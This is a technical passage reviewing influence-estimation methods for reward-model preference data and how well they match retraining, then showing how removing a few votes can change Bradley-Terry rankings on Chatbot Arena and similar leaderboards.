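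In a layer with thousands of weights, DataInf can strongly discount only a few directions, and it treats the rest much as gradient similarity does. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in a layer. In a layer with d weights, the squared length of a training gradient, gⱼᵀgⱼ, is then on average 10d times as large as λ, so the correction depends almost entirely on the gradients' directions rather than their lengths. DataInf reduces the score in each direction by a fraction equal to the average squared cosine between that direction and the training gradients. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these fractions add up to 1, so only a few of them can be large.

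In the 91-feature example, with Kwon and colleagues' damping, the exact inverse gives the dissenting pair on a rare feature 9.1 times the score of the one on the common feature, but DataInf gives it only 1.1 times. Gradients in real networks overlap more than in this example, which is probably why DataInf still improved on gradient similarity in their tests. But a preference pair on an unusual topic may well have more influence than its DataInf score indicates.

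### Compressing the gradients

DataInf needs two backward passes because the gradients are too large to store. Min and colleagues compressed them so that one pass is enough. They shuffle the 42 million entries of a gradient, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, divide the list into 65,536 equal bins and add up each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. Each compressed gradient takes up 256 KB instead of 160 MB, so 100,000 fit in 24.4 GB.

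The compression works because DataInf uses gradients only in dot products. Each bin contains about 640 of the original entries. The dot product of two compressed gradients therefore includes the products of matching entries, which add up to the true dot product, and products of mismatched entries. The random signs make the mismatched products equally likely to be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel. The remaining error is typically about 1/256 of the product of the two gradients' lengths. That is small for closely related pairs, but it could change the ranking of pairs whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to the validation gradient.

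For 100,000 preference pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92.3 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The saving grows when a developer tries several validation sets, such as one that favours concise answers and another that penalises flattery. With the compressed training gradients stored, each new set needs only its own gradients and a minute or two of arithmetic, whereas uncompressed DataInf has to process the training data again. In the experiment on flattery, the scores with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93, which shows that compression preserves DataInf's scores but doesn't show whether those scores are accurate. Min and colleagues could not compare them with the exact influence function, because computing it for a model of this size is infeasible.

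### Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps more of the Hessian by using the structure of a network layer. Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs, so that it has MP weights. When the layer processes one token (a word or part of a word), the gradient for each weight is the product of an input value and the gradient for an output. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, and that different layers do not interact. It can then represent the layer's curvature by two much smaller matrices:

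- A, the average product of every input with every other input, which has M rows and M columns
- S, the average product of every output gradient with every other, which has P rows and P columns.

Inverting A and S separately is enough to invert their combination. When M = P = 4,096, the layer's full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) makes this approximation more accurate. It uses A and S only to choose a set of perpendicular directions, then measures the curvature along each one from the data. To apply the inverse, it expresses the validation gradient in these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back. For a layer with as many inputs as outputs, storing the directions and curvatures takes three times as much memory as the weights.

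Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to pretrained language models with up to 52 billion parameters, none of which had undergone preference training. They used only the weights in the feed-forward layers. They found the method about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. Once the inverse was fast to compute, the training gradients became the bottleneck, since searching a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. They therefore processed many queries together, computing each training gradient only once. This step is less of an obstacle for reward models because preference datasets are far smaller.

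EK-FAC and DataInf also treat labels differently when they estimate curvature. Grosse and colleagues stress that the labels should be drawn from the model's own predictions. For a reward model, this would mean flipping each pair's label with probability 1 − σ. A pair's average contribution to the last layer's curvature is then σ(1 − σ)φφᵀ, which matches the true Hessian. Using the actual labels gives (1 − σ)²φφᵀ instead, which is 19 times too large for a pair that contradicts the model at σ = 0.05 and 19 times too small at σ = 0.95. In a method that inverts the resulting matrix, a mislabelled pair on a rare topic could greatly inflate the estimated curvature along its own gradient and so receive too low a score. DataInf mostly avoids this error because its correction hardly depends on the lengths of the gradients.

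A preference pair also complicates K-FAC's independence assumption, because the pair's gradient is a sum over all the tokens of two responses, with opposite signs for the chosen and rejected ones. For a similar problem with long texts, Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, but used the full summed gradient to measure the curvature along each direction. The same solution should work for reward models.

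### One bit per coordinate

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, September 2026) combined EK-FAC with much stronger compression. Its method first multiplies every gradient by the inverse square root of the damped curvature. Apart from its sign, the influence score is then the dot product of two of these scaled gradients, since their two inverse square roots multiply to give the full inverse. The method keeps the directions with the highest curvature and uses principal component analysis to find a smaller set that captures most of the variation among training gradients. For each remaining coordinate, it stores only whether the value is positive or negative, plus one number per weight matrix for the average size. The validation gradient keeps its full precision.

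For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces the storage per training example from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB, a factor of about 540,000. Min and colleagues' compression factor was about 640, but they started from much smaller LoRA gradients. Processing one example took 0.247 seconds on an NVIDIA B200 GPU, so 100,000 examples would take about seven hours. The method also stores data that all examples share, including a matrix of about 1 GB for each of the model's roughly 450 weight matrices.

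Heo and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the results of retraining GPT-2, a small language model. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they measured only how well the method's rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC. These larger models were trained on example answers rather than preference pairs. The method could also apply to reward models, since the Bradley-Terry loss is the two-option case of the loss it was designed for.

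### Substitutes that need only forward passes

Zhang and colleagues avoid per-pair gradients altogether. They train a second copy of the model on the validation set and compare its loss on each training pair with that of the original model:

loss difference = (loss under the original model) − (loss under the validation-trained model).

If the pair agrees with the validation data, learning from those data should lower the loss on the pair, so the difference is positive. To see the connection with influence, suppose the second model is one small gradient step from the first. Its weights are θ − ηg_val, and the loss difference is approximately η g_valᵀgᵢ, which is gradient similarity with the sign reversed and multiplied by a constant. The actual second model trains for many steps, so the match is only approximate.

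Their other substitute, the implicit reward margin, is the chosen response's implicit reward under DPO minus the rejected response's, and it uses no validation data. Its counterpart in an ordinary reward model is the reward margin, which ranks preference pairs in the same order as a baseline that Min and colleagues call self-confidence.

For both substitutes, a high value indicates a helpful pair, so the sign must be reversed to match the influence scores used here. The loss difference had a correlation of 0.77 with influence on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The margin had a correlation of 0.67 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but this fell to 0.06 by the fifth pass over the data. This is probably because the margin mainly identifies pairs that contradict the model, and after several passes the model has memorised many of them, so their margins are similar to those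 of other pairs. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two measures, keeping only pairs in the middle range of both.

On 5,000 training pairs and the 1-billion-parameter model, the two forward passes took 4 minutes 59 seconds, while computing what Zhang and colleagues call exact influence took 9 hours 58 minutes. Their exact influence replaces the Hessian with the identity, which makes it gradient similarity, so the correlations above measure agreement with gradient similarity. The time for the forward passes excludes training the second model.

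The ten-hour baseline is also slow. It took 4.35 seconds per training pair on an H100 processor, while Min and colleagues needed about 0.4 seconds per pair to compute and compress gradients for a model eight times as large. At that rate, computing the gradients for Zhang and colleagues' 5,000 training pairs and 3,000 validation pairs would take less than an hour. The comparison is rough because the hardware, texts and number of trained weights differed, but it suggests that the speedup from using forward passes is closer to 10 times than to the 120 times in the published timings.

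### Comparing activations

Other methods compare the network's internal states, or activations. Min and colleagues used two of them as baselines. For each pair, they joined the activations for the chosen and rejected responses into one list, then measured how far each training pair lay from the validation pairs. One baseline uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average validation pair, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary. The other uses the distance to the k-th nearest validation pair.

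Both methods need only a forward pass, but neither estimates a counterfactual. A large distance means that a pair is unusual compared with the validation set, not that it is harmful. A correct comparison on a rare topic may be farther away than a mislabelled one on a common topic. The last-layer influence function also works from activations and takes little more compute, but its sign shows whether a pair helps or harms.

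### Differentiating through the training run

The methods so far look at the finished model or at a few checkpoints. Researchers can also treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate its result with respect to the weight of a pair. Let δₜ be the rate at which the model's weights at step t change as pair i gets extra weight. For gradient descent,

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)δₜ − ηgᵢ(θₜ),

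where Hₜ is the Hessian at that step. The last term is the direct push from the pair. The factor I − ηHₜ describes how the other pairs then counteract earlier pushes.

This equation connects several of the methods above. Leaving out Hₜ gives TracIn. If the curvature c in some direction and the pair's gradient stay constant for K steps, the total effect is the gradient multiplied by

−[1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ]/c.

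When curvature is high or training is long, this approaches −1/c, as in the influence function. When curvature is close to zero, it approaches −ηK, as in gradient similarity. A short training run therefore acts much like damping, which matters for reward models because developers often train them for a single pass over the data.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called SOURCE. SOURCE divides training into a few segments, treats gradients and curvature as constant within each, and estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. It requires a curvature estimate and a set of training gradients for every segment.

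MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), avoids these approximations by following the training steps in reverse. One reverse sweep gives the derivative of a single measurement, such as the validation loss, with respect to the weight of every training example. The sweep has to reconstruct the model's state at each step and takes several times as much compute as training. The data order and random seeds must also stay fixed, so the result describes only one run. A single sweep could be feasible for a developer with one reward model and one validation set, but the published tests of SOURCE and MAGIC used other kinds of model.

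The table compares the methods. A pass is one run through all the training pairs. The counts exclude processing the validation set, which takes much less computation.

| Method | What it stores | Passes | Largest reward or preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One validation gradient | 1 backward | 1B, reward model and DPO |
| TracIn with k checkpoints | k copies of the trained weights | k backward | None found |
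| Conjugate gradients | A few vectors as long as the list of trained weights | Repeated Hessian products on 20 pairs, then 1 backward | 1B reward model |
| DataInf | A few vectors as long as the list of trained weights | 2 backward | 8B reward model |
| DataInf with compression | 256 KB per pair | 1 backward | 8B reward model |
| EK-FAC | Directions and curvatures for each layer | 2 backward on a sample to fit the curvature, then 1 backward | None found; 52B pretrained model |
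| One-bit projection | 115.6 KB per example at 32B, plus shared matrices | EK-FAC fitting, then 1 backward | None found; 32B supervised fine-tuned model |
| Loss difference and implicit reward margin | A second trained model | 2 forward, after training the second model | 8B, DPO |
| Activation distances | Two lists of activations per pair | 1 forward | 8B reward model |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and curvature for each segment | Curvature fitting and at least 1 backward per segment | None found |
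| MAGIC | Checkpoints from the training run | 1 reverse sweep through training per measurement | None found |

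## How closely do the estimates match actual retraining?

Influence methods stack several approximations, and only retraining can show how large their combined error is.

### Yardsticks built from retraining

The simplest check is to delete one training example, retrain, and compare the change in the measurement with the estimate. Researchers repeat this for a few dozen examples and report the correlation between the estimated and actual changes.

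A leave-one-out effect describes what an example adds when all the others are present. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead estimate an example's average effect across many smaller datasets. The researchers train models on random subsets of the data and record one output of each, such as its score for a particular test image. They then fit a linear regression to predict that output from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient estimates its influence.

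Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. If training examples are added one at a time and the model is retrained after each addition, an example's value is the average change in performance when it is added, over all possible orders. An example is equally likely to take any position in the order, so with 100,000 pairs, half of the weight falls on datasets of fewer than 50,000. Data Shapley can therefore rank pairs differently from leave-one-out retraining, which measures only the effect of removing a pair from the full dataset.

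The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an influence method predicts the results of retraining. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data, often half of it, and measure the validation loss for each subset. They also add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset and use these sums to predict how the losses will rank. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

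Suppose four preference pairs have influence scores of −0.04 (A), −0.03 (B), 0.01 (C) and 0.05 (D), where a positive score means the pair is harmful. The table shows all six subsets of two pairs, with an invented loss after retraining for each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.07 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.03 | 2 | 0.58 | 3 |
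| B, C | −0.02 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |
| A, D | 0.01 | 4 | 0.66 | 5 |
| B, D | 0.02 | 5 | 0.61 | 4 |
| C, D | 0.06 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

Four subsets are one rank off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the LDS is 1 − 6 × 4/(6 × 35) = 0.89. The LDS depends only on the order of the subsets, so it would be the same if every influence score were ten times too large.

Retraining on random subsets makes the effects of preference pairs easier to detect than removing one pair at a time. If the effects of individual pairs add up, the totals for random halves of a dataset of n pairs vary about √n/2 times as much as the individual effects do, or about 158 times as much for 100,000 pairs. But a high linear datamodeling score (LDS) shows only that a method's estimates are accurate in aggregate, and the method could still badly misjudge the few pairs that a reviewer would look at first.

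Heo and colleagues calculated the LDS for GPT-2 from 100 models, each trained on half of a Wikipedia dataset, which takes about as much computation as 50 full training runs. For their larger models, they measured agreement with EK-FAC instead. To justify this substitute, they compared 28 combinations of method and storage size on GPT-2. Combinations that agreed better with EK-FAC on the 20 most influential examples tended to have a higher LDS, with a correlation of 0.95. This supports the substitute for GPT-2, but the comparison can't rule out that EK-FAC itself becomes less accurate in larger models.

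### Why estimates and retraining diverge

Influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining well for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but often not for neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided this discrepancy into five parts and measured each one.

The largest parts come from three differences between what an influence function estimates and what retraining does:

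- The loss of a neural network has many minima. An influence function estimates how the weights would shift near the minimum that training found, while retraining from scratch may lead to a different one.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights. Retraining has no such penalty.
- Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. If they resume training without one example, much of the change comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.

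The other two parts are calculation errors, one from using a first-order approximation and one from solving for the inverse Hessian inexactly. In most of the networks, these were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues also found that more damping reduces both calculation errors but moves the estimate further from what retraining would give.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between the estimated change in test loss and each of three alternatives for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits.

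| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Continuing from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted 20 random examples per network. With so few, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so the first column shows no detectable relationship. The last column shows a strong relationship for most networks.

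The proximal Bregman response function describes how the trained model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while holding its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. The new weights minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ) − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

Dⱼ measures how far the prediction for example j has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term favors a higher loss on the deleted example i, and the last term is the damping penalty.

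For preference pairs, Dⱼ is, up to a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss with the label replaced by the trained model's own probability. If the model gives the chosen response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, the pair's label becomes 0.7 for the chosen response and 0.3 for the rejected one. The model already matches these labels, so the Dⱼ terms initially have zero gradient, even if training stopped early, and only the deleted pair starts to change the weights.

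Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate this response, and that the response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems reasonable for a developer who wants to know why an existing reward model prefers long answers. But a developer deciding whether to delete a pair and retrain needs to know how retraining would change the model, and the first column of the table gives no reason to trust the estimates for that.

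The estimates may match retraining somewhat better for reward models than for these classifiers. Reward model training runs usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they may end closer together than runs that start from random weights. But damping and early stopping affect reward models too, especially when developers make a single pass over the data.

### Effects smaller than the noise

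The match may also be poor because the effect of one pair can easily be smaller than the variation between runs that use the same data but different random seeds.

If the earlier one-weight reward model is trained on 100,000 preference pairs instead of 100, still split 80 to 20, removing one dissenting pair lowers the validation loss by only 0.00001. Distinguishing an effect of size δ from seed noise with a standard deviation of s, at two standard errors, takes about 8(s/δ)² runs with the pair and as many without it. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.001, testing a single pair takes 80,000 runs with it and 80,000 without it. Using the same seed for both runs helps only if training stays on nearly the same path after the deletion.

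Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They disagree with researchers who have taken the weak correlations as evidence that influence functions don't work for neural networks. They treat each training run as a random draw from the distribution of models that a dataset can produce, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. A good method should predict this difference, but no method can be expected to predict the outcome of a single run. The paper reports that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

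Removing a training point can change the average prediction across retraining runs, which the LDS captures, or another property of the distribution, such as how much the runs disagree. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. Something similar could happen in a reward model when a single pair covers a rare topic. Without that pair, each run might score the topic differently, which an average over runs would hide. The f-INE method also uses the difference between distributions, which it measures with a hypothesis test.

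Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. They differentiate through the training run and prove that, if training converges to a local minimum quickly enough, the result approaches the influence function, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof requires long training with shrinking steps, so it gives little reason to trust the estimates for a reward model trained for one pass.

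Seed noise and the gaps that Bae and colleagues measured can both contribute to the mismatch between estimates and retraining. Seed noise may explain some of the near-zero correlations with retraining, but it matters much less for the proximal Bregman response, which starts from the trained weights. Averaging influence scores over several trained models makes sense for cleaning a dataset that will train future models, while explaining the behaviour of one deployed reward model calls for scores from that model.

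### Removing everything that teaches a property

Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with the noise by removing many examples at once. They chose something a language model could learn, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filtered out the sentences that seemed to teach it. To filter out the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence that mentions both names and some that mention only one. They then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one.

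They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Removing the sentences evidently caused these errors, so an influence method should rank those sentences highly. The training corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients.

On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but the top of the ranking was mixed. For models trained on about 5 billion tokens, the table shows what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property, using the best result from any method.

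| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" rather than "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. A simple keyword search beat all three on "himself" and "herself", with a perfect score.

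A sentence without the property can still have helped the model learn it, so the shares are not accuracy rates. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "himself" after "the boy". For facts, the link was often looser. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were short fragments, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to dividing each gradient by its length. They used only one seed, so chance may explain some of the differences between methods.

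These figures come from ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version of a test item minus their influence on the incorrect one. For "himself" and for words like "anymore", ranking by the correct version alone was not enough. Preference data have an advantage here because the gradient of a validation pair already contrasts a chosen response with a rejected one. But the two responses usually differ in many ways, while the sentences in these tests differed by only a word or two. A training pair can score high on a validation set about length even if its annotator did not favour length, so a reviewer still has to read it.

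### Evidence from reward models

Studies of preference data have mostly judged influence scores by their usefulness rather than their accuracy. Min and colleagues could not compute the exact influence function for comparison, and they judged their scores on tasks such as detecting biased labels and helping annotators judge more like experts. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did retrain their reward model, but they removed pairs in groups, which tests whether a ranking is useful for pruning, not whether the estimate for any one pair is accurate.

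In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used influence scores to explain how preference training changes a model's trustworthiness. They trained four language models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%.

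To trace these changes to the data, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju computed DataInf scores for each stage of training. For the models trained with PPO, they used the reward model's loss. They never tested the scores by retraining without the highest-scoring pairs. Their evidence is that the average scores fit the observed changes on the benchmarks, and that a few training pairs that look harmful to a human reader mostly received the expected scores.

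The average scores are weak evidence because they would be exactly zero in a model trained to a minimum of the loss, whatever it had learned from the data. DataInf compares every pair's gradient with the same vector, and at a minimum these gradients cancel. The published averages lie between −0.020 and 0.152, on a scale where the most influential pair has a score of 1 or −1. They probably reflect training that stopped short of a minimum, or the team's conversion of the fully trained weights into LoRA form before computing the scores.

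The team also argues that the method is theoretically sound because the loss functions are convex, but the derivation requires convexity in the weights, and these losses are convex only in the model's outputs.

Researchers rely on indirect tests largely because retraining takes so much compute. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that even the LDS takes hundreds of retraining runs. Their benchmark for attribution methods in language models, *DATE-LM*, therefore grades methods on practical tasks, such as finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Vitel and Chhabra similarly propose measuring the share of deliberately corrupted examples that a method finds, instead of retraining.

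A method can pass such tests without estimating the effect of retraining. Jiao and colleagues found that simple baselines, including classifiers that ignore the trained model, sometimes matched or beat attribution methods. These methods also did much worse at finding unsafe examples when the harmless data included polite refusals of dangerous requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. A reward-model influence score that finds mislabelled pairs may likewise reflect unusual wording or topics.

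Retraining checks take far less compute when only the reward model's last layer is trained. The features of every response stay fixed, so a developer can compute them once and refit the last layer without running the network again. With a penalty on large weights, training this layer is the same kind of problem as the logistic regressions for which Bae and colleagues found all five parts of the discrepancy to be small. Good agreement in this setting would not show how accurate the estimates are when training also changes the earlier layers.

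## Can a handful of comparisons change a Bradley-Terry ranking?

For public chatbot rankings, researchers can calculate directly whether a handful of comparisons changes the order. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking site, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. As in reward-model training, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, but it ignores the text of the answers and gives each language model a single score.

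One public set of 57,477 votes compares 64 language models, so the fit estimates only 64 scores. The loss is convex and has a single minimum, so refitting is fast and the result doesn't depend on a random seed. Anyone can delete some votes, refit the scores and see whether the order has changed.

### Searching for the most influential votes

It is hard to know which votes to delete. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, point out that there are more than a billion ways to remove four data points from 400, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. They propose the approximate maximum influence perturbation, which estimates the largest change that removing a small share of the data can cause. They developed it for economics and used it to find one household out of 16,500 in a study of small loans in Mexico whose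 removal changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive.

Huang and colleagues adapted the method to rankings. To test whether a leading model A can fall behind a model B, they do the following:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and compute the gap, which is A's score minus B's.
2. Estimate each vote's leave-one-out effect on the gap, −(1 − σ)uᵀH⁻¹φ. Here φ has a 1 for the vote's winner and a −1 for its loser, and u has a 1 for A and a −1 for B.
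3. Sort the votes by this effect and select those whose removal shrinks the gap most, up to a budget such as 1% of all votes.
4. Add up the selected effects to predict the new gap.
5. Refit the model without the selected votes and check whether B is now ahead.

To test the top five places instead of the first, the method repeats this check for pairs with one model inside the top five and one outside, starting with the closest scores and stopping at the first swap. For about 50,000 votes, checking both first place and the top five takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

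Suppose models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with a weaker model C 200 times. A won 180 of its comparisons and B won 178. Relative to C, A's score is ln(180/20) = 2.197 and B's is ln(178/22) = 2.091, so A leads by 0.106.

B's losses to C contradict the fitted scores, so each has a large pull on B's score, 0.89. The curvature for B's score is 200 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 19.58, so removing one loss should raise the score by 0.89/19.58 = 0.045. Removing one of A's wins should lower A's score by only 0.006, because the model gave A a high probability of winning. The method therefore selects B's losses for removal.

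| B's losses removed | Predicted gap | Gap after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 3 | −0.030 | −0.040 |

Removing three particular votes out of 400 puts B in first place, although none of the three involved A. Removing any two votes would not be enough, and removing three at random would put B ahead of A only about once in 7,000 attempts.

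### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to five collections of votes on language models, two of which also have versions with AI judges. The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the top-ranked model.

| Collection | Judges | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
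| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Site visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | Site visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Site visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues had the later model GPT-5.1 compare the answers, it picked GPT-4's both times.

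These votes may well have been careless, but we can't tell that from their influence. The fit uses only the names of the two models and the result, so any other loss by the same GPT-4 version to the same opponent would have had the same influence.

Lower places were just as easy to change. Removing three votes swapped the models in fifth and sixth place, and removing a single vote swapped those in tenth and eleventh. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

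MT-bench was the only collection of votes on language models whose top rank survived the removal of 1% of the data. It has 80 carefully designed questions that test skills such as mathematics and reasoning, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain its robustness. The number of votes per model can't explain it, since the average model appears in fewer votes on MT-bench (about 1,100) than on Chatbot Arena (about 1,800).

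But the size of the lead also matters, and it varies within MT-bench. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also had to remove 92 expert votes to change which model ranked first, but only 13 to change which two models ranked highest. The judges and questions were the same, so part of the robustness at the top must come from the leader being well ahead. With only six models in MT-bench, it is hard to separate the effect of vote quality from the effect of the gaps between models.

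Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested label flips. On MT-bench, reversing 46 votes had the same effect on first place as removing 92. The influence formulas give the same two-to-one ratio for evenly matched competitors.

Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more robust rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing the top rank took fewer votes with human judges (2 versus 9), but changing the top three took fewer with AI judges (24 versus 29). On MT-bench, the AI-judged rankings were more fragile at every rank Huang and colleagues tested. The human and AI versions also differ in size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the judges.

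### Why a flip is certain and robustness is not

Every flip in the table is certain, because Huang and colleagues refitted the scores without the selected votes and saw the order change. They used the influence estimates only to choose which votes to remove, so poor estimates could not have produced a false flip. A smaller set of votes might also have been enough, so each count is an upper limit on the number of removals needed.

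When the method finds no flip, either the ranking is robust or the method selected the wrong votes. The method adds up the effects of removing each vote on its own, but removing one vote can change the effect of removing another. In the example above, B lost to C 22 times. The method predicts that removing all 22 losses would raise B's score by 22 × 0.045 ≈ 1 point, but B would then be unbeaten and its fitted score would have no finite value. Refitting corrects such errors for the votes the method selects, but it can't reveal a more damaging group that the method missed.

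Statisticians call this problem masking: several data points have a large effect together, although none stands out alone. Removing one vote at a time and recalculating the influences after each removal can help. Huang and colleagues did not do this, because they only needed to show that damaging groups of votes exist.

Such counts can be far above the minimum. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed five votes to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, while Huang and colleagues removed two. On Webdev Arena, the counts were 179 (1.7% of the data) and 18. Differences in data preparation may account for some of this gap. But a developer who had only the higher figure would wrongly conclude that the Webdev ranking can withstand the loss of any 1% of its votes, when removing 18 is enough to change the leader.

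### Are narrow leads bound to flip?

The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so it is not surprising that two votes could swap them. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, the leader lost first place in 23 of them. Deleting a random 1% typically shifts an estimate by about a tenth of its standard error, so a flip rate of 23% implies a lead of roughly 0.07 standard errors, which is far too small to show that either version was better.

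Broderick and colleagues show that this pattern is general. A finding's sensitivity to removing a few points depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data. In a large enough dataset, removing a small share of the points can always overturn a finding of "no significant difference". The result for first place on Chatbot Arena therefore reflects the strict ordering of tied models more than the power of individual votes.

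A lead can be statistically clear and still depend on a small part of the data. The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of data points, N, grows, but the effect of removing the most influential 1% does not shrink. If the influences follow a normal distribution, Broderick and colleagues' formula implies that removing that 1% can shift an estimate by about 0.027√N standard errors, which is 2.7 standard errors for 10,000 data points and 27 for a million.

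A study of a health-insurance lottery in Oregon had data on about 22,000 people. Most of the estimated health benefits were significant at the 1% level, but removing around 0.5% of the people reversed the sign of most of the estimates.

Removing a small number of votes can also change the leader when its lead is wider. When Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required removing another 38 votes. When they removed all votes involving the models in second to fifth place, it required another 63, about 0.1% of the data. They also tested a ranking that places one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. In that ranking, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

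Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter condition, requiring the overtaking model to lead by more than the confidence intervals. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average, but reversing between 7 and 33 results was still enough in each of their seven datasets, two of which record sports matches. Moving a model several places is also harder. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that a rise of two or three places took just under 2% of about 100,000 votes.

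How much this fragility matters depends on how people use the ranking. In the abstract of a later keynote, Huang and colleagues argue that people want the top model to do best on future tasks, but that the tasks behind a ranking are typically not a perfect random sample of those future tasks. A ranking that depends on 0.1% of its votes might change if the site attracts slightly different visitors next year. A confidence interval doesn't cover this possibility, because it accounts only for the chance involved in drawing a random sample.

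### Near-unanimous votes

A few votes can also matter when the comparisons are lopsided. Suppose A beats C with a probability of 0.99, C beats B with a probability of only 0.02, and nobody has compared A with B. The Bradley-Terry model still implies a probability for that contest, because the differences between scores add up:

- A's score exceeds C's by ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595.
- C's score exceeds B's by ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.892, so C is well behind B.
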